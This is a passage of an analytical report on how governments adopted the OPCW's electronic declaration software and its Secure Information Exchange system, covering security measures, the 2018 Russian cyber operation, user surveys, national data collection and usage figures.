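The terms on mistakes changed less. If a file is incomplete, the sender must amend it or resend it in full, explaining how the new version relates to the old one. The 2025 terms extend this rule to incorrect files. A sender can also recall something sent by accident, but must tell the Secretariat why. The Secretariat can recall its own transmissions too. A recall presumably works best before the recipient has downloaded the file, since SIX has no obvious way to remove a copy from the recipient's computer.

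SIX is optional even for registered governments, which can send one document through it and the next by hand, and can leave the system whenever they choose. They have some reason to keep delivery by hand available, because the Secretariat provides SIX "as a courtesy" and may change or close it at any time. The Secretariat also accepts no responsibility for failures in components from outside suppliers.

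### Letters that contain another country's data

A declaration contains one government's information, and that government can decide whether to send it through SIX. A transfer discrepancy letter is harder to handle because it contains information from two governments. A letter about the mismatch in the earlier example has to give both Germany's figure and the importing country's.

The 2014 terms left these letters for later, but governments soon asked for them. In 2016 the Secretariat was studying the legal position and planning a way for governments to exchange classified information with each other through SIX, but delays in setting up the prototype pushed that work into 2017. The Secretariat adopted a simpler solution, in which it receives documents from one government and passes them to the other, as the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2018) describes.

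According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2017), the Secretariat could at first send the letters through SIX only if both the exporting and the importing country had registered. Otherwise it sent paper copies. If the two governments had chosen different levels of classification, the higher one applied.

This meant that a government could join SIX and still receive paper letters because a trading partner had not joined. In the thiodiglycol example, Germany's registration would not have changed how this letter was sent if the importing country had stayed out. The benefit of joining therefore depended partly on how many others had joined, so the first countries had little incentive to sign up.

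The 2025 terms removed the condition, so the Secretariat may now send documents to a registered government even if they contain information from countries that have never registered. In 2025 it used SIX to send discrepancy letters to 44 States Parties and redacted copies of other countries' declarations to 35, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). It sent its annual verification report through SIX to only two States Parties. Eleven designated laboratories, which analyse samples for the OPCW, also use the system.

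The change means a government can no longer keep its data out of SIX by not joining, and one that distrusts the system may object. But the recipient would have received the same information on paper, and an encrypted file is not obviously easier to intercept than an envelope. Requiring every country's consent would also have let the countries least interested in SIX limit its usefulness for everyone else.

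### Keeping the system secure

Keys expire, so both sides have to replace them. At the end of 2015 the Secretariat finished working with users to update keys that were close to expiring. It replaces its own public key every two years, according to the OPCW's 2022 status report. If a user's key expires, the Secretariat stops sending that person anything through SIX until it receives a new key.

Replacing a key protects only files encrypted with the new one. Someone who copied an encrypted declaration in 2019 and later stole the private key that opened it could still read it, even if the Secretariat had changed its key many times since. Both sides therefore have to destroy old private keys or protect them as carefully as current ones.

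The Secretariat has also changed how people log in. Between late 2017 and mid-2018 it removed an extra login layer, put a specialised firewall in front of the portal to block malicious web traffic, and introduced two-factor login, so a stolen password is no longer enough to get into an account. In May 2020 it opened a new portal linked to the OPCW's general login page for governments, and in 2021 it renewed the second factor for all users.

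Internal and external experts audit the system regularly. The annual updates mention these audits but not their results, so governments that rely on the updates have to take the security of SIX partly on trust. The OPCW could publish the date and scope of each audit without revealing weaknesses that would help attackers.

This upkeep makes work for users, many of whom need SIX only a few times a year. An official may return to it in March and find that a key or token has expired or that a colleague with access has left. In 2022 the OPCW reported that most problems involved faulty accounts and that problems peaked around the filing deadlines, when most people used the system. It planned to check accounts before each round of declarations so that users could fix any faults in time. This was sensible, because an official who cannot log in on 31 March has little time to arrange delivery by hand.

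### The 2018 operation and the limits of encryption

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence disrupted an operation against the OPCW by Russian military intelligence (the GRU), according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Four officers had set up equipment near the OPCW's offices and were preparing to break into its networks, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), which reproduces the Dutch press release. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that they were targeting the Wi-Fi network and that the head of Dutch military intelligence said they had not breached the OPCW's security. Data on a laptop from the operation suggested that someone had also used it in Lausanne to hack into World Anti-Doping Agency computers.

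The Dutch government made the operation public on 4 October and briefed the OPCW's Director-General the same day. The OPCW (2018) said it had seen more cyber activity since early that year and had taken measures in response.

Eight days later, the OPCW's *Request for the Establishment of a Special Fund for Cybersecurity* (2018) proposed moving €777,175 from an earlier budget surplus into a fund for computer security, physical security and business continuity (plans to keep working in an emergency). The request cited new threats in general and "critical-level" findings by the OPCW's internal auditors about its business continuity planning, but did not mention the Russian operation. Governments had been discussing these costs in talks on the 2019 budget, so the fund was probably not just a reaction to the news.

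The OPCW's member states approved the Special Fund for Cybersecurity on 20 November 2018 (OPCW, *Establishment of a Special Fund for Cybersecurity*, 2018). By September 2020, the remaining €440,027 was committed or about to be, and the Director-General asked for another year (OPCW, *Financial Status of the Special Fund for Cyber Security*, 2020). That November, the United Kingdom gave about £700,000 to a trust fund with similar purposes (OPCW, 2020).

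The operation described by the Dutch government targeted the OPCW's own networks rather than files in transit through SIX. This makes sense for an attacker because encryption protects a declaration only between the official's computer and the Secretariat's. An intruder on the official's computer could read the declaration before encryption, and one in the right part of the Secretariat's network could read it after decryption, along with declarations from many other countries. The OPCW had a classified network for confidential data by 2003, so a break-in through the Wi-Fi would not necessarily have reached the declarations.

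Someone who broke into the SIX portal itself would gain less, because the official encrypts the files before uploading them and the intruder could not read them without the private key. The intruder might still learn which governments had sent something and when, and could disrupt the service just before a deadline. The email text accompanying a file is not encrypted, and the 2025 terms tell users to keep classified information out of it.

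Encryption can also hide malicious software from the firewall in front of the portal, which examines web traffic but cannot inspect the contents of an encrypted file. If malicious software on an official's computer had infected the declaration, the signature would still be valid, and the Secretariat could detect the infection only after decrypting the file.

People with legitimate access are a separate risk. In February 2020 the OPCW (2020) reported on an investigation into two inspectors over possible breaches of confidentiality. The case concerned the inquiry into an alleged chemical attack at Douma in Syria, not industry declarations. Both inspectors had signed secrecy agreements, which forbid disclosing confidential information without permission and still apply after staff leave. The OPCW's confidentiality policy also has rules for handling information and dealing with breaches. Secretariat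 staff need to read the declarations to do their work, so the Secretariat has to rely on such rules and on limiting who can open each file.

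## Surveys and case reports from National Authorities

Six months after EDNA's first release, the OPCW began asking officials what they thought of it. It held four user forums between 2009 and 2013 and surveyed governments before two of them. The resulting reports are a good record of what users wanted, although the Secretariat wrote them and gave few numbers.

### The four user forums

| Forum | Setting | Attendance | Survey replies |
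|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2009 | Half a day, after talks on industry issues | Not reported | No survey reported |
| 1 July 2010 | One day at OPCW headquarters | 26 people from 18 States Parties | 33 States Parties |
| 11–12 July 2012 | During an Executive Council session | 13 people from 10 States Parties | 40 States Parties |
| November 2013 | During the annual meeting of National Authorities | Not reported | No survey reported |

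At the informal first forum, users could give a presentation or, if they could not come, email their comments, according to the OPCW's *Meeting for the Users of the Electronic Declaration Tool for National Authorities* (2009). For the more structured second forum, the Secretariat emailed and faxed a questionnaire to the governments that used EDNA five weeks beforehand. The OPCW's *Report of the Second User-Group Forum for the Electronic Declaration Tool* (2010) describes how staff presented the results at the forum and then led a discussion of them. Staff also warned participants that they were not committing to fulfil any request, because each one needed further analysis.

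Between 2010 and 2012 the number of replies to the questionnaire rose, while attendance at the forum fell by almost half. The fall probably had more to do with travel than with interest, since an official can answer a questionnaire without leaving the office. An OPCW flyer called the forum an annual event, but there was none in 2011.

In 2013 the Secretariat held the forum during the annual meeting of National Authorities, when many of the relevant people were already in The Hague. It held the training the following week, during the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all member governments. Users pointed out that most National Authority staff did not attend the Conference and asked for the training to be moved too, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth User-Group Forum for the Electronic Declaration Tool* (2014).

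### What users asked for and when they got it

| Request | First reported | Delivered | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better checks and reports | July 2010 | September 2012, in EDNA 2.5 | 2 years |
| Schedule 1 module | July 2010 | January 2014, in EDNA 3.0 | 3½ years |
| Secure electronic transmission | July 2010 | July 2014, as SIX | 4 years |
| Exchanges between governments about trade mismatches | November 2013 | By 2018, through the Secretariat | Up to 5 years |
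| Shared use by several offices | July 2010 | February 2020, in EDIS | 9½ years |

Users wanted better checks, including clearer warnings, reports they could filter and sort, and comparisons with earlier years' declarations. The comparisons would help find wrong but plausible figures, which EDNA was bad at catching.

The OPCW was already planning to improve reports in its next release, which helps explain why this request had the shortest wait. In July 2012 it gave forum participants a trial version of EDNA 2.5 on CD and asked for comments by 6 August. The final version came out about six weeks after that deadline, which left time to fix faults but not to redesign much. By late 2013 "more than 70%" of the States Parties using EDNA had upgraded, so a sizeable minority were still without the improvements.

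Users told the OPCW in 2012 that the Schedule 1 module would spare them a separate paper process. Some of the governments that asked for the module in 2010 already had their own Schedule 1 software and may have wanted to stop maintaining it.

The OPCW called for an acceptable way of filing electronically as early as 2003. In 2010, several governments raised secure transmission, and representatives of industry and the European Union gave examples of electronic filing from their own work. The Secretariat replied that sending declarations over the internet raised security concerns and needed a thorough analysis. In 2012, secure transmission was the main theme of the forum, and staff presented a risk analysis and an outline design.

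Shared use took by far the longest. The Secretariat had scheduled it after EDNA 2.5 and the Schedule 1 module, but both were ready by January 2014, so waiting for them accounts for less than half of the delay.

EDNA's design probably explains more of it. Officials installed EDNA on a computer with its own database, and the program would have needed major changes before several offices could work on the same declaration. EDIS is a web application, according to the OPCW's *Electronic Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities* (2020), and this makes sharing much easier. The OPCW may have decided to wait for a new program rather than rebuild the old one.

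The Secretariat also had more to gain from secure transmission than from shared use. Late declarations delay its own work, including inspection planning, as the OPCW (2025) noted when explaining why it built SIX. Shared use mainly saves work in national capitals. There is no direct evidence that this difference affected the OPCW's priorities, but it would be fairly normal for an organisation with few programmers to choose between requests on that basis.

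### Why the 2012 survey was too optimistic

Two years before SIX opened, 40 governments answered the 2012 survey about sending declarations through a secure electronic channel. Most said the topic was important and liked the Secretariat's plan. Their reservations were mostly about the security of confidential data, the cost, and whether the channel would work with their existing computer systems. The Secretariat concluded that "no major constraints" would stop governments from using the channel.

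That conclusion may hold for the governments that answered, but they were not representative. About four in five States Parties did not reply. The Secretariat ran the survey to prepare for a forum of EDNA users, and its 2010 questionnaire had gone only to the "EDNA-user community". Governments that already used EDNA had found a computer for it, persuaded their security staff to allow it and trained somebody to run it. A country still filing on paper might have failed at any of these steps, and it would face the same problems again with a secure channel.

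The governments surveyed were also responding to a system that did not yet exist, and it is easier to support an idea before anyone has to generate encryption keys or get a ministry's approval. The published summary is little help in judging that support because it gives neither the wording of the questions nor the number of governments that expressed each reservation, and a "majority" of 40 could be anywhere from 21 to 39.

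The 2013 pilot was a better test than the survey because governments had to try the system. Ten States Parties took part, and seven completed every step. The five that described their experience at the forum (Argentina, Bulgaria, India, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) praised the Secretariat's instructions and support. But three participants did not finish, even though all ten had volunteered and had staff on hand to help, and the OPCW's report gives no reason. Ten participants are too few for the exact rate to mean much, but the result suggests that practical obstacles were more common than the survey implied.

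Another obstacle, which the survey results don't show, is that some governments file electronically but also send a paper copy, which they describe as the "authoritative" version. The Secretariat then has to compare the two, so electronic filing adds work as well as saving some. In its *Electronic Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities* (2021), the OPCW was still asking these governments to stop sending paper where possible. Better software would not solve this problem where a government's own rules require a signed document.

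### How three countries collect their data

Before a National Authority can use EDNA or SIX, it has to get figures from companies. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) describes what this requires. The government has to choose an agency to collect the data, and a National Authority may have little experience working with private industry. The government also needs the power to make companies answer, preferably in a uniform format so that officials can add up the results. Companies' deadline has to fall well before the OPCW's. Sweden required companies to report by 15 January, which left officials about ten weeks before the OPCW's deadline.

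| Country | Who enters the data | Who checks it | How it reaches the OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Companies and other organisations, online | The online system, then the National Authority | The National Authority sends it through SIX |
| United States | Companies, online or on paper | The Commerce Department | The State Department forwards it |
| New Zealand | Companies, when the foreign ministry requires it | Probably the foreign ministry | Probably through the ministry's mission in The Hague |

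#### The United Kingdom

British companies update a pre-filled online form that includes their list of suppliers and customers from the previous year. According to the CWC UK National Authority's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies, the system checks that every mandatory field is complete and that the total amounts of chemicals add up. It will not accept the form until the company has corrected any errors. Officials then review each form and can return it for correction, but they cannot see drafts before submission.

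Checking the form at this stage has an advantage over checking it in EDNA because the person who sees the warning works at the company and can look up the right figure. If an official in London found the error a month later, somebody would have to telephone the plant.

The system also allows for staff absences. A company can register several employees, and one can take over a declaration that another has started. A second person, usually someone senior such as the company secretary, also receives notice of the deadline.

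Most of the British National Authority's work comes from small users. Britain has no minimum threshold for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so even a very small quantity goes into the national totals. The number of organisations declaring unscheduled organic chemicals fell from 132 in 1997 to 66 in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The number supplying small figures for national totals fell only from 281 in 2004 to 253 in 2025. An online form is particularly useful for small users because there are many of them and each has little to report.

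It is harder to show that the system made Britain's declarations arrive sooner. DECC, then the energy department, reported that in 2009 the National Authority still sent out its forms electronically, with paper copies on request. The National Authority sent its declaration for 2008 to The Hague on 19 March 2009. With the online system and SIX, it sent the declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, one day earlier in the year. Two dates are not much evidence, and officials may aim for the middle of March. The system may still have saved work or prevented errors, which the dates would not show.

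#### The United States

American companies have been able to file online since January 2004, almost five years before EDNA came out. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2004), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set the rules for Web-DESI, the Web-Data Entry System for Industry. The bureau, which deals with the chemical industry, reviews companies' submissions for completeness and accuracy, then compiles a report for the State Department, which is the National Authority. The State Department also collects declarations from the Defense Department and other agencies, then forwards everything to the OPCW.

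Much as in Britain, a company can copy an old declaration to start a new one, but getting access takes more effort. For each site, the company must send the Bureau of Industry and Security a separate letter on company letterhead, signed by a senior official and by each person who will use the system. Under the bureau's *Web-DESI account instructions*, the company decides whether each person may only view declarations, edit them, or edit and submit them. According to the bureau's *Web-DESI Procedures*, staff then give users their account details by telephone, and the company must keep a log of everything it submits.

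Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information Regarding Declaration, Reporting, and Advance Notification Requirements*, an electronic submission legally counts as an official document, as if a company official had signed it on paper. This avoids the problem of treating a paper copy as the authoritative version, at least between companies and their government. The bureau can still ask a company to file again in writing, for any reason.

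Web-DESI remained optional in June 2026, so the bureau has to run a paper system alongside it. Under the regulations, companies must send paper declarations by fax, post or courier. The fax option may be out of date, because the bureau said in 2025 that it had removed a fax machine it used to help companies file.

That remark comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025), which also gives unusually detailed workload figures. The bureau received 675 declarations, reports and notifications. Three full-time employees handle them, at a cost of about $424,000 a year, or roughly $630 per filing. The bureau keeps the data behind a firewall in a closely restricted part of the department's network.

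The statement also says that Web-DESI has "considerably reduced the burden on industry". This is plausible, but the statement's figures do not measure the effect of filing online, because the bureau bases its estimates of how long each form takes on a trial with nine companies held before the programme began.

The estimates suggest that better forms can save only a limited amount of time. A plant making unscheduled organic chemicals needs about 5.3 hours to prepare a full declaration. If nothing has changed since last year, it can send a one-page "No Changes" form instead, which takes 5.1 hours. This saves only about 12 minutes of typing, because the company still has to gather its production data to check whether anything has changed. The 129 companies or sites that sent this form would have saved about 26 hours in total. Online forms that copy last year's answers probably save similarly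 little time, although they may also reduce errors.

There is little record of companies' own opinions of the system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) invited public comments on the forms, but nobody sent any. Companies may be content with the system or may not think a routine notice is worth answering.

#### New Zealand and other smaller declarers

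New Zealand has nine sites that make unscheduled organic chemicals above the threshold, according to MFAT, its foreign ministry. The OPCW has inspected all nine and returns to one about every two years. The head of the ministry can send anyone a written notice requiring them to supply information for a declaration, according to Tanzman and Kellman's comparison of national laws. Officials at New Zealand's mission in The Hague handle its regular dealings with the OPCW.

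A country with only nine company declarations a year has no reason to build its own online system. At the American estimate of 5.3 hours each, the declarations take companies about 48 hours in total. Even if an online system cut that by a quarter, the 12 hours saved would not cover the cost of a programmer. An official can read the nine forms and use the OPCW's free software to turn them into a declaration.

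New Zealand declares little, but it is a rich country with a well-staffed government. Its experience is a poor guide to that of a National Authority with one official, who may have other duties and an unreliable internet connection. Countries with such authorities are also less likely to have answered the surveys, so the evidence is weakest for the governments that most need help.

Malaysia's system is closer to what many middle-income countries might use. Its National Authority for Chemical Weapons Convention, in the foreign ministry, lets companies download the prescribed forms, code lists, and a flow chart for identifying organic chemicals. Failure to file is an offence. If companies return the forms on paper or as ordinary documents, someone has to retype the figures.

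Since 2020, EDIS has offered such countries an alternative. It lets company representatives enter their own data and send it to the National Authority electronically, which is the main function of the British and American systems. This also meets a 2010 request from users for more help gathering data from scattered sources. The OPCW promoted the feature in its 2020 and 2021 notes, but neither gives the number of countries that use it.

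### Why some governments keep their own software

The United States had a working system before EDNA existed, so switching would have meant paying to replace it and retraining companies. National systems also do more than prepare the OPCW's declaration. The British system records each site's suppliers and customers. The American one includes a form that a plant can file early in the year to opt out of inspections if it expects to produce less than the threshold. The OPCW does not need most of this information, so there is little reason to store it in the OPCW's software.

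The number of companies matters too, because EDNA was a poor fit for a government that wanted hundreds of them to enter their own figures at about the same time. Confidentiality is another likely reason for a government to have its own database. The government can then decide who sees a company's data and send the OPCW only what the Convention requires.

The common file format makes this arrangement possible, but exporting the data can be awkward. Franzke (2009), in *EDNA Generated Declarations*, told the first forum that the Secretariat had received seven electronic declarations for 2007, before EDNA was available. Five used the CTFS format and two used XML, and all seven needed minor technical adjustments. Most of the EDNA files for the following year loaded without trouble.

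A government with its own software also has to adjust its export again whenever the OPCW changes its forms or code lists. A large country can spread the cost over hundreds of declarations, but a country with nine would find it hard to justify. This may be why only five States Parties used software other than EDNA or EDIS for their declarations for 2020.

India has a large chemical industry but submits its declarations with the OPCW's EDNA program rather than separate software. It does so even though it requires declarations from traders and from plants below the thresholds as well as from larger plants, according to its National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the same office's *EDNA* page, the reasons are less paper, less manual data entry and faster processing. A government that had not invested in its own system by 2008 had much less reason to build one once the OPCW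 offered EDNA for free.

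## Usage counts: which states adopted the tools

The OPCW publishes separate figures for its declaration software and for SIX. For the software, it counts the annual declarations on past activities (ADPAs) that include data files its database can read. Governments usually make these files with EDNA or EDIS. For SIX, it counts registered governments and the documents they send, whatever the file type. A government that sends EDNA files on a CD by pouch is an electronic filer but not a SIX user, while one that uploads a scanned paper form to SIX is a SIX user but not an electronic filer.

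### Electronic filing by year

According to the OPCW, governments have been able to file declarations electronically since 2006. Only seven did so for 2007, the last year before EDNA, compared with 40 in 2012.

| Year filed | Electronic filers | EDNA | EDIS | Own software | Share of governments with something to declare | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40 | – | – | – | – | 91% |
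| 2013 | 42 | 38 | – | 4 | 55% | 92% |
| 2014 | 48 | 43 | – | 5 | 60% | 93% |
| 2015 | 52 | 47 | – | 5 | 59% | 93% |
| 2016 | 58 | 53 | – | 5 | 64% | 96% |
| 2017 | 59 | 54 | – | 5 | 69% | 97% |
| 2018 | 55 | 50 | – | 5 | 71% | 96% |
| 2019 | 53 | 48 | – | 5 | 60% | 96% |
| 2020 | 48 | 38 | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| 2021 | 54 | 29 | 20 | 5 | 67% | 95% |
| 2022 | 53 | 24 | 24 | 5 | 70% | – |

Most of these counts are from 31 May, two months after the deadline, so they leave out governments that filed later. Until 2020, the column for governments using their own software is the total minus EDNA users. The 2022 share is based on the 76 governments that, according to the OPCW, had something to declare and had filed by the end of May.

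Two of the shares are higher than the OPCW's own figures. *Electronic Submissions of Annual Declarations on Past Activities* (2019) gives 55 per cent for that year because the Secretariat divided 53 by all 97 governments that had filed, including eight with nil declarations. The Secretariat's figure of 65 per cent for 2018 appears to contain the same mistake.

The published counts appear to stop in 2022. The OPCW's annual report for 2023 describes EDIS training and planned improvements, but neither that report nor the one for 2024 gives the number of governments using the program. The missing counts make it hard to judge the OPCW's remark that there was too little demand for a new version.

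Electronic filing grew until 2017 and then levelled off. The number of governments with their own software barely changed, so EDNA accounts for almost all of the growth. Seven governments used EDNA for the first time in 2015, according to the OPCW's *Electronic Submissions of Annual Declarations on Past Activities* (2015), and five more did in 2016. The number of governments filing electronically rose by only four in 2015, so at least three of the previous year's electronic filers had gone back to paper or had not yet filed.

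After that, new users became rare. The OPCW trained people from 39 countries in 2017 and 54 in 2018, but gained only one new EDNA user each year. Many trainees probably came from countries that already used EDNA or had nothing to declare, so the training may not have been wasted. But most governments likely to adopt the program seem to have already done so.

The fall in 2018 may only reflect late filing. The OPCW's *Electronic Submissions of Annual Declarations on Past Activities* (2018) gives 55 electronic filers at the end of May, down from 59 the year before, and 50 of the 55 used EDNA. The following January, the OPCW put the number of EDNA users for 2018 at 56. If the other six filed over the summer, the total number of electronic filers for 2018 was 61, the highest on record. The OPCW welcomed an "upward trend" in the May document and again wrote of an increase in 2019, after another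 fall. The reported counts rose over the decade as a whole but fell in those two years.

### The switch from EDNA to EDIS

The OPCW surveyed all States Parties about EDNA in 2017, decided in 2018 to stop improving it, and ended EDNA training in 2019. It had expected to release EDIS in August 2019, but the official version came out in February 2020, weeks before the ADPA deadline. Only five governments used EDIS that spring, while the number of EDNA users fell by ten, so the total dropped to 48. The pandemic and the change of software probably both contributed, but the figures don't show how much each did.

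According to the OPCW, EDNA and EDIS had 24 users each by 2022. The total of 48 was lower than the 54 that EDNA alone had in 2017, so EDIS seems to have replaced EDNA in offices that already filed electronically, without bringing in many new ones. Users had waited almost ten years for the shared-use feature, which may have made their work easier but did not noticeably increase their number.

EDNA also stayed in use after the OPCW stopped supporting it. An office with a working program and a file from last year has little reason to learn new software for a task it does once or twice a year. India may be an example. Its National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention names EDNA on a web page, but the page is undated, and the office may have switched since.

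### Why 60 per cent of governments covered 93 per cent of sites

In 2014, 48 of the 80 governments with something to declare (60 per cent) filed electronically, and their electronic files covered 93 per cent of all declared sites, according to the OPCW's *Electronic Submissions of Annual Declarations of Past Activities* (2014). The share of sites is higher than the share of governments because countries with large chemical industries mostly file electronically. In 2013, the 42 electronic filers declared 4,633 sites this way, an average of 110 each. The 34 governments that filed only on paper had at most 412 sites in total, or about 12 each.

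The Secretariat's workload depends more on the share of sites declared electronically than on the share of governments that do so. By 2014 staff had to retype the details of only about one site in 14, so persuading every remaining government to switch would have saved much less work than the first 40 had saved by switching.

Schedule 1 facilities, which the Convention controls most strictly, are the exception. Governments declared only three of 28 electronically in 2013, before EDNA had a module for them. The share rose to 35 per cent in 2014 and 62 per cent (18 of 29) in 2021, still far below the 95 per cent for all sites. According to the OPCW, 22 of the 24 governments with such facilities filed at least some of their data electronically in 2021, so some of them evidently kept their Schedule 1 data on paper. They may regard these sites as too sensitive, or may see no point in changing the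 procedure for a single facility. Typing in the remaining 11 facilities takes the Secretariat little time, but a typing error would matter most in these entries.

### Registrations for SIX

| Date | Governments | Individual users | ADPAs sent through SIX that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 9 | 16 | – |
| End of 2015 | 29 | – | 15 |
| End of 2016 | 38 | 60 (August) | 28 or 31 |
| End of 2017 | 46 | – | 33 |
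| End of 2018 | 56 | 97 (July) | 46 |
| End of 2019 | 59 | 101 (July) | 46 |
| End of 2020 | 60 | – | – |
| End of 2021 | 61 | 107 (July) | 38 |
| End of 2023 | 63 | 119 | – |
| End of 2024 | 66 | 126 | – |
| 30 April 2025 | 67 | 124 | 40 so far |
| 21 April 2026 | 69 | 137 | 42 so far |

There are two figures for 2016 because the OPCW first reported 31 declarations and later gave 28.

SIX grew quickly at first, from nine governments at the end of 2014 to 29 a year later and 38 at the end of 2016. It had 56 by the end of 2018, but gained only 13 more over the next seven years or so.

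Ten governments joined in 2018, the largest rise after 2015. Secretariat staff visited two National Authorities in late 2017 and six more in 2018 to help them set up SIX. The OPCW credited these visits in particular for the faster growth. This is plausible, since three of the ten volunteers in the 2013 pilot did not finish. However, the OPCW did not name the countries it visited, and governments also tend to register in the months when they prepare declarations. In 2019, when the OPCW relied mainly on meetings at its conferences, three governments joined.

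The 69 governments registered for SIX in April 2026 are 36 per cent of the 193 States Parties. This share understates SIX's adoption, because only 90 governments had anything to declare for 2024. If all 69 were among those 90, SIX would cover 77 per cent of them. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since some registered governments may have nothing to declare.

The easier terms of May 2025 have so far mostly helped governments that had already joined SIX. Over the following year, the system gained two governments and 13 users. The two new governments could have registered at most eight people, so at least five of the additional users came from countries that had joined earlier.

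### Regional shares

The OPCW divides its members into five regional groups. The Western European group also includes countries such as the United States and Australia.

| Group | August 2016 | July 2021 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 36% | 29.5% | 32.2% | 26% |
| Asia | 22% | 24.5% | 26.6% | 26% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 17% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 23% |
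| Eastern Europe | 22% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 16% |
| Africa | 3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 9% |

Africa's share more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, but part of the increase may come from a change in whether the OPCW counted governments or individuals. It describes all of these percentages as shares of "users", a word it applies to both. The 2021 percentages fit the 61 registered governments, four of them African, but not the 107 individuals. The 2025 percentages fit the 124 individuals, five of them African, but not the 67 governments. The 2026 percentages fit either count, so Africa could have had six registered governments or 12 or 13 individual users.

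If the 2026 figures refer to individuals, the number of African users more than doubled in a year. If they refer to governments, they should be compared with the 2021 figures, and the number of African governments among the users rose by two in almost five years. The numbers are small in both cases.

Africa's low share is less surprising given how few of its governments file declarations. Ten African governments had something to declare for 2024, or 11 per cent of the world total, according to the OPCW's published filing list. A 9 per cent share for the region would be close to its share of declaring countries.

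### How many declarations go through SIX

In its 2025 update, the OPCW stated that it had received 77 ADPAs by 30 April, 40 of them (51.9 per cent) through SIX. The total of 77 is probably too low. The filing list, published a year later, shows that 88 of the 101 governments that eventually filed for 2024 had done so by 30 April 2025, which would put the share sent through SIX at about 45 per cent.

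Another count supports the figure of 88. The OPCW had received 93 ADPAs by the end of May 2025, and five of the dates on the list fall in May, which leaves 88 by the end of April. Since 76 governments had filed by the 31 March deadline, a total of 77 would mean that only one declaration arrived in April, but the list shows 12.

Staff may have prepared the update before registering the latest declarations. They may also have meant to exclude nil declarations. Without those, 79 governments had filed by 30 April, and 40 is about 51 per cent of 79, close to the published share. "About half" is therefore a fair description of the share among declarations that were not nil, provided that none of the 40 was nil.

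The figure for 2026 has a similar problem. The OPCW reported that 42 of 72 ADPAs, or 58.3 per cent, had come through SIX by 21 April. But 72 is also the number of governments that had filed by 31 March, so the total may leave out declarations that arrived in April. In 2025, 11 more declarations arrived in the first three weeks of that month. If 11 more also arrived in April 2026, the total was 83 and the share about 51 per cent. But if the 42 also leaves out April arrivals, 58 per cent is right for declarations filed on time. The actual rise over the year may therefore be smaller than the apparent six points.

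The number of ADPAs sent through SIX peaked in 2018 and 2019, at 46 each year. The OPCW called the 2019 figure a "significant increase", although it was the same as in 2018. By 2021 the number had fallen to 38, even though two more governments had registered. The 2019 and 2021 figures should be comparable because both were reported as of the end of July. The counts for 2025 and 2026 stop in April, so they miss some late filers.

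Registrations are therefore a poor measure of use. In 2018 the 56 registered governments submitted 46 declarations, a ratio of about 82 per cent. The ratio was 62 per cent in 2021 and 61 per cent in April 2026.

### The effect of the pandemic

The OPCW noticed more use of SIX in 2020 and suggested that this "may well have been" because the pandemic made it harder to deliver documents in person. The running total of documents that governments have sent through SIX supports this. According to the OPCW, it rose by 232, from 703 in July 2018 to 935 a year later. Over the next two years it rose by 604, or about 302 a year. From then until April 2025 it rose by only about 213 a year, so the faster pace did not last.

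The extra documents were more likely amendments and replies to letters than ADPAs, since governments sent fewer ADPAs through SIX in 2021 than in 2019. Without SIX, an embassy official would have had to carry those amendments and replies to the Secretariat.

The pandemic also did little to bring new governments into SIX. Registrations went from 59 at the end of 2019 to 60 and then 61, although the OPCW thought the pandemic had demonstrated the benefit of replacing hand delivery. This may be partly because, under the terms then in force, governments still had to register through the diplomatic channel, which the pandemic had disrupted.

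### Documents sent to governments

Registered governments can also receive documents through SIX, which gives even those with short declarations a reason to join. In 2025, 44 governments received their letters about trade mismatches this way. The OPCW reported that ADPAs for 2023 contained mismatches involving 89 governments. If the number was similar for 2024, about half of the governments that needed a letter received it through SIX.

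The new terms were in force for only part of 2025, which may explain why just two governments received the yearly verification report through SIX. The OPCW plans to distribute its next report through SIX in 2026, so that year's figure will be a better test of demand.

### Why use is uneven

Both tools are optional. This allows a government to ignore them but does not explain why it would want to.

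The best explanation for the remaining paper declarations is that many governments have very little to declare. For 2024, 12 of the 90 governments with something to declare reported only national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals. An official reporting a few trade figures can fill in a paper form faster than they can install and learn a program. In the 2013 figures, paper filers had about a dozen sites each, which fits this explanation.

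Declaration size explains less about which states adopted SIX, because a one-page declaration can take as long to travel by diplomatic pouch as a thousand pages. However, a small declarer must do as much work as a large one to set up keys and accounts, and it uses them less often.

Governments' use of their own software explains almost none of the gap. The OPCW already counts the five governments that use their own tools as electronic filers, and a government with its own tool can still use SIX. Britain uses SIX for all its declarations, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*.

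National law is an obstacle to electronic filing for some governments. The OPCW acknowledged in 2014 that some countries' laws always require a paper copy, which takes precedence over the electronic one. It did not say how many countries were affected, so the requirement could account for a few of the paper filers or many of them.

Staff changes and lapsed accounts probably explain part of the gap between registering for SIX and using it. SIX had 126 active users at the end of 2024 and 124 four months later. Another government joined during those months, so at least three people had left the system. SIX averages about two users per country, so one departure can leave an office with only one person who knows how to send a declaration. The account checks the OPCW planned in 2022 would help, but its 2025 and 2026 updates mention only general maintenance and security audits, so it is unclear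 whether the checks became routine.

These problems cannot account for all of the 27 registered governments that had not sent an ADPA through SIX by 21 April 2026. Some had nothing to declare, others had not yet filed, and some may have registered mainly to receive documents.

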